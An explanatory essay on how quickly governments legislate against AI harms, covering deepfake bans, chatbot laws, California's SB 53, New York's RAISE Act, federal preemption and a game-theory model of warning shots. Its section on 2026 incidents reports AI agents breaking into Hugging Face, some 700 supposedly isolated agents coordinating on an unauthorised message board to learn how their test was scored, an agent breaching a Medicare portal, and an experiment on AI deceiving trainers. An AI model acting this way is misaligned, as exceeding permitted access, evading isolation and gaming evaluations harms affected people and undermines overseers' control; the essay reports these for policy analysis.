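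On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to be offline was governed by Estonian law. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are stopping such tools from spreading. It is too early to call enforcement a failure, but the ban will be harder to enforce against sites based outside Europe than against the app stores and social networks that send them customers.

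### The delay in the same law

The amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses students or helps decide asylum claims. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Agence Europe reports that the Greens and the Left welcomed the ban but accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act.

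In the same months, the same legislators dealt with one harm that has recognisable victims and with others that mostly do not. A woman can see what happened when someone used Grok to undress her in a picture, and she can show it to a journalist, but an applicant rejected by a biased program gets the same email as other rejected applicants and may never know that a program was involved.

The official reason for delaying the high-risk rules is different, and partly true. Companies need technical standards before they can comply with those rules, and the standards were not ready. No company needs a standard to stop selling a nudification app. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the governments' announcement, also presents the package as a step towards a more competitive Europe, and a ban on fake nudes costs European industry almost nothing.

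### Chatbots and children

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Less than a year later, on 13 October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots, which imitate friends or romantic partners. Their makers must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. They must also keep sexual material from users they know are minors and remind those users to take breaks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

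Newsom vetoed a stronger bill the same day. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage things like self-harm. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it, and Newsom argued that it might in practice keep teenagers from using chatbots at all. The same bereaved parents supported both bills, so sympathy for the victims cannot explain why only one became law.

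Laws addressing slower harms to children may take much longer. In remarks reported in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute told a conference in Dublin that it took whistleblowers and companies' internal studies to produce enough evidence for action on social media. He said chatbots make the problem harder because conversations with them are private and often one-to-one. A child's gradual withdrawal from friends, unlike a suicide, leaves no date or transcript.

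### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Campaigners for AI safety laws relied on warnings, because the catastrophe they feared had not happened and there were no victims to testify. The best-known warning came in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

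In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they were careless. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether anyone was using them for dangerous purposes.

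Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

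New York's RAISE Act was scaled back in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than in California, but the requirements don't take effect until January 2027.

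SB 53 took 28 months from the 2023 statement, only about eight months longer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act took from Berry's discovery. It also came before the harm it is meant to prevent, which is rare among safety laws. It differs from the deepfake laws mainly in that those made it a crime to publish a fake nude, while for the most capable AI systems legislators dropped every rule that might have stopped a release and kept the ones that make companies describe what they are doing.

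### Congress and the states' laws

The federal debate has been more about whether states may make their own AI rules than about what the rules should be. Supporters of overriding state laws say that developers cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress has nothing to replace the state laws with.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year halt to enforcement of state AI laws, in the House's budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 to 1 in July |
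| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | The order cannot itself repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft: three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, with audits of leading developers twice a year | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| September 2026 | Senate draft: override of state laws, a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |

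Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the House draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and consumer groups attacked the draft for freezing the states' protections, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the Senate negotiators' draft went further on safety.

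In 2025 the House wanted states to give up their AI laws for ten years and offered nothing in return. By September 2026, sixteen months later, senators who wanted to override state laws were offering federal powers stronger than anything in SB 53. Congress's veto points help explain the change, because state laws stay in force unless both chambers agree to override them. Supporters of an override therefore have to offer federal rules to win votes.

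Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Child safety is the exception to the dispute over state laws. The December 2025 order directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but not those protecting children.

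The table compares the laws using the same clocks. For laws on catastrophic risk, the law clock starts with a warning because there was no visible harm.

| Law | Start | Law clock | Delivery clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | October 2023, fake images in Texas | Nearly 20 months | None for the crime, 12 months for platforms |
| EU ban on nudification apps | December 2025, Grok | 6 months | 5 months until it applied |
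| California's companion chatbot law | October 2024, Garcia's lawsuit | Just under 12 months | 11 weeks |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | April 2021, Commission's proposal | 38 months | At least 3½ years |
| California's SB 53 | May 2023, extinction statement | 28 months | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | May 2023, extinction statement | Nearly 31 months | 12 months |
| Federal law on catastrophic risk | May 2023, extinction statement | None after 42 months | None |

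### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been talking on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

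California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months later. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Such a lawsuit can rely on laws that predate the event, so it needs no vote.

An OpenAI agent had also breached a portal for Australian Medicare data in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The three-month delay matters when measuring the speed of a response, because a government cannot respond to an incident that only the company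 knows about. The incident reports that California and New York require are meant to prevent such delays.

The quickest response came before the public knew what had happened. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer standards, The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and had been ready since 2024.

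| Event | Government action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software flaws, April 2026 | Executive order on the cybersecurity of frontier AI | About two months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | California's lawsuit | Four months |
| Medicare breach, known to Canberra from September 2026 | Plans for tougher rules | No law after about three months |
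| Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026 | Agency's call to switch standards | Three days before the public announcement |

Officials made all of these responses under powers they already had, not new statutes, much as the Federal Reserve did when it rescued AIG in 2008. The lack of a new statute is weak evidence that the break-in has failed to move legislators, since even well-known disasters have taken from 12 weeks to more than two years to produce a law. The Senate's September draft, which includes a power to block a release, appeared two months after the break-in and was tougher than the House's June draft. This resembles what happened after earlier disasters, when legislators added strong clauses to bills already in progress. But different people wrote the two drafts, so the break-in may have had nothing to do with the difference.

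### Victims, money and rivals

The table sets four kinds of AI harm against the conditions that might explain how fast governments acted.

| | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbots and minors | Catastrophic risk | Cyber weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who can speak | Yes | Yes, mostly parents | No | Few |
| Decision-makers exposed | Yes, personally | As parents | In theory | Yes, through government networks |
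| Organised opposition | Weak | Strong against limits on access | Strong | Weak |
| Text or plan ready | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China as an argument | Hardly used | Hardly used | Against new rules | For acting quickly |

Politicians have an unusual stake in deepfakes because their faces are all over the internet. Lena Schilling, the Austrian MEP who complained about the unenforced EU ban, had been a target herself. Melania Trump championed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Berry's family got the images removed only after a senator took up their case. An AI catastrophe would in theory threaten politicians as much as anybody, but they don't notice the risk in their own lives, just as they didn't notice the harm from lead in petrol.

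Whether a law passed quickly tracks the strength of the opposition at least as closely as the presence of victims. Cruz's staff worked hard to keep companies from opposing the bill, according to an advocate quoted in Capitol Releases, and Snapchat and Meta ended up backing it. The remaining critics had little money and were arguing against a grieving, articulate teenager. Most were defenders of encryption and privacy, who warned that the removal rule could harm private messaging.

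By contrast, laws on catastrophic risk would govern the main product of some of the richest companies in the world. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The fund cannot explain the veto of SB 1047 eleven months before its launch, when companies relied on ordinary lobbying. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing particular proposals in practice.

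Victims and weak opposition usually occur together, so it is hard to say which matters more. The most useful cases are those with only one of the two. California's two chatbot bills had the same victims behind them, but the one that industry fought harder failed, so opposition was enough to stop it. SB 53 had no victims behind it and passed once the companies' main objections were gone.

Having a text ready does not distinguish the fast group from the slow one. SB 1047 was a finished bill, and *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Readiness does help explain differences in speed within the fast group, because Britain had an offence it could bring into force, the EU had an amendment it could add to, and Washington had to start from scratch.

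Rivalry with China affects the debate over powerful models far more than the debate over fake nudes, which give no country an advantage. Opponents of strict rules on powerful models argue that such rules would give China the lead. Rivals can still cooperate a little when both feel exposed. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what the two countries may build.

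### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about AI often hope for a "warning shot", a disaster small enough to survive and frightening enough to make governments act. Chesterman comes close to this view, writing that major change in global institutions "requires crisis" and giving the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. Critics of the idea think its supporters misunderstand how people learn from disasters.

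Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster would serve as a warning only if people already accepted that such an event would prove the danger, could recognise it quickly, and knew what to demand next. Suppose that an AI running intensive-care equipment let several thousand patients die. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and lawyers would encourage whichever account suited their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. The campaigners therefore want to focus on persuading the public now, and they find it callous to hope for a disaster.

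Even experts can disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. Researchers had long said that an AI deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When an experiment showed something like this, they argued about whether it was the kind of deception they had meant.

Others agree that most of the work has to come before any triggering event, but think it should include preparing for that event. Older arguments about AI risk assumed that the first serious failure would also be the last. Today's models have uneven abilities, and companies replace them often, so a system might well attempt something dangerous and fail. Governments also find it easier to respond to a failure they have seen than to a forecast. But they may respond badly, by banning the wrong thing or by treating one fix as a complete solution. Supporters of preparation therefore want to draft proposals and decide in advance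 which events should lead to which actions. One risk is that people waiting for an event may put off the persuasion needed for it to have much effect.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. The break-in at Hugging Face had a clear cause, and OpenAI explicitly called it a warning. Smith reports that AI was still rarely the main issue in the autumn election campaign, as the campaigners for a pause would have predicted. But wide public understanding may matter less than those campaigners think. Congress passed the 1938 drug law with little public pressure, and governments reacted to the cryptographic findings before the public had heard of them. In both cases a few informed officials had a solution ready.

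Attention can also fade before it produces anything binding. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, governments met in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain to discuss AI safety, and several founded institutes to study it. Within two years, Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the successor summit had "action" in its name instead of "safety". Chesterman reports that many attendees found that summit closer to a trade show.

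A more pessimistic argument comes from game theory. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy an AI that can match or exceed people at every mental task. The prize is worth *V* and goes entirely to whoever deploys first. Deployment costs *I* and turns out safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

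*Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*Follower: −(1 − π)D*

The leader does better than the follower whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. The expected loss from disaster appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so its size doesn't affect who wants to go first. Suppose deployment costs 10 and is safe four times in five. The table shows how large the prize must be in three cases, before and after a warning shot makes both rivals think a disaster would be three times as bad.

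| Smallest prize at which | Disaster costs each rival 100 | Disaster costs each rival 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first beats coming second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Going first has a positive expected value | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Deployment benefits the two rivals together | 62.5 | 162.5 |

With a prize of 50, each rival would deploy both before and after the warning, for fear that the other would. This would be a reasonable gamble for the winner before the warning, but afterwards the winner would deploy despite expecting to lose by it. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". The warning raises the top of that range from 37.5 to 87.5, while the bottom stays at 12.5. If each rival also believes that its own system is safer than the other's, a warning can speed up the race.

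Tan concludes that a warning shot works only if it leads someone to change the payoffs. One way is to require a large deposit from developers before deployment, which they forfeit if they release a system without independent safety certification. In the example, a deposit of 200, twice the loss to each rival, would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment benefits both. The formula applies if a developer loses the deposit only when the system proves unsafe. If any uncertified release forfeited it, as Tan's description implies, a deposit of 40 would be enough. The other way is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be 40 per cent in this example.

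The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy anyway, so waiting would not prevent the disaster. If each rival could trust the other to wait, both could avoid the loss, and its size would matter a great deal. Tan discusses a RAND study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice before the race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable when the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. A warning shot could then help by persuading each side that the other is frightened too, and a channel for reporting incidents might make this easier.

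A government can also impose a deposit only on companies within its reach, and no authority can collect one from both American and Chinese developers. The idea is more practical within one country, and California's suit against OpenAI is a weak version of it. If the state wins, a developer will have paid for careless testing. But the state would collect after the harm, whereas Tan wants the money set aside before release, because no court would be left to order payment after the worst disasters.
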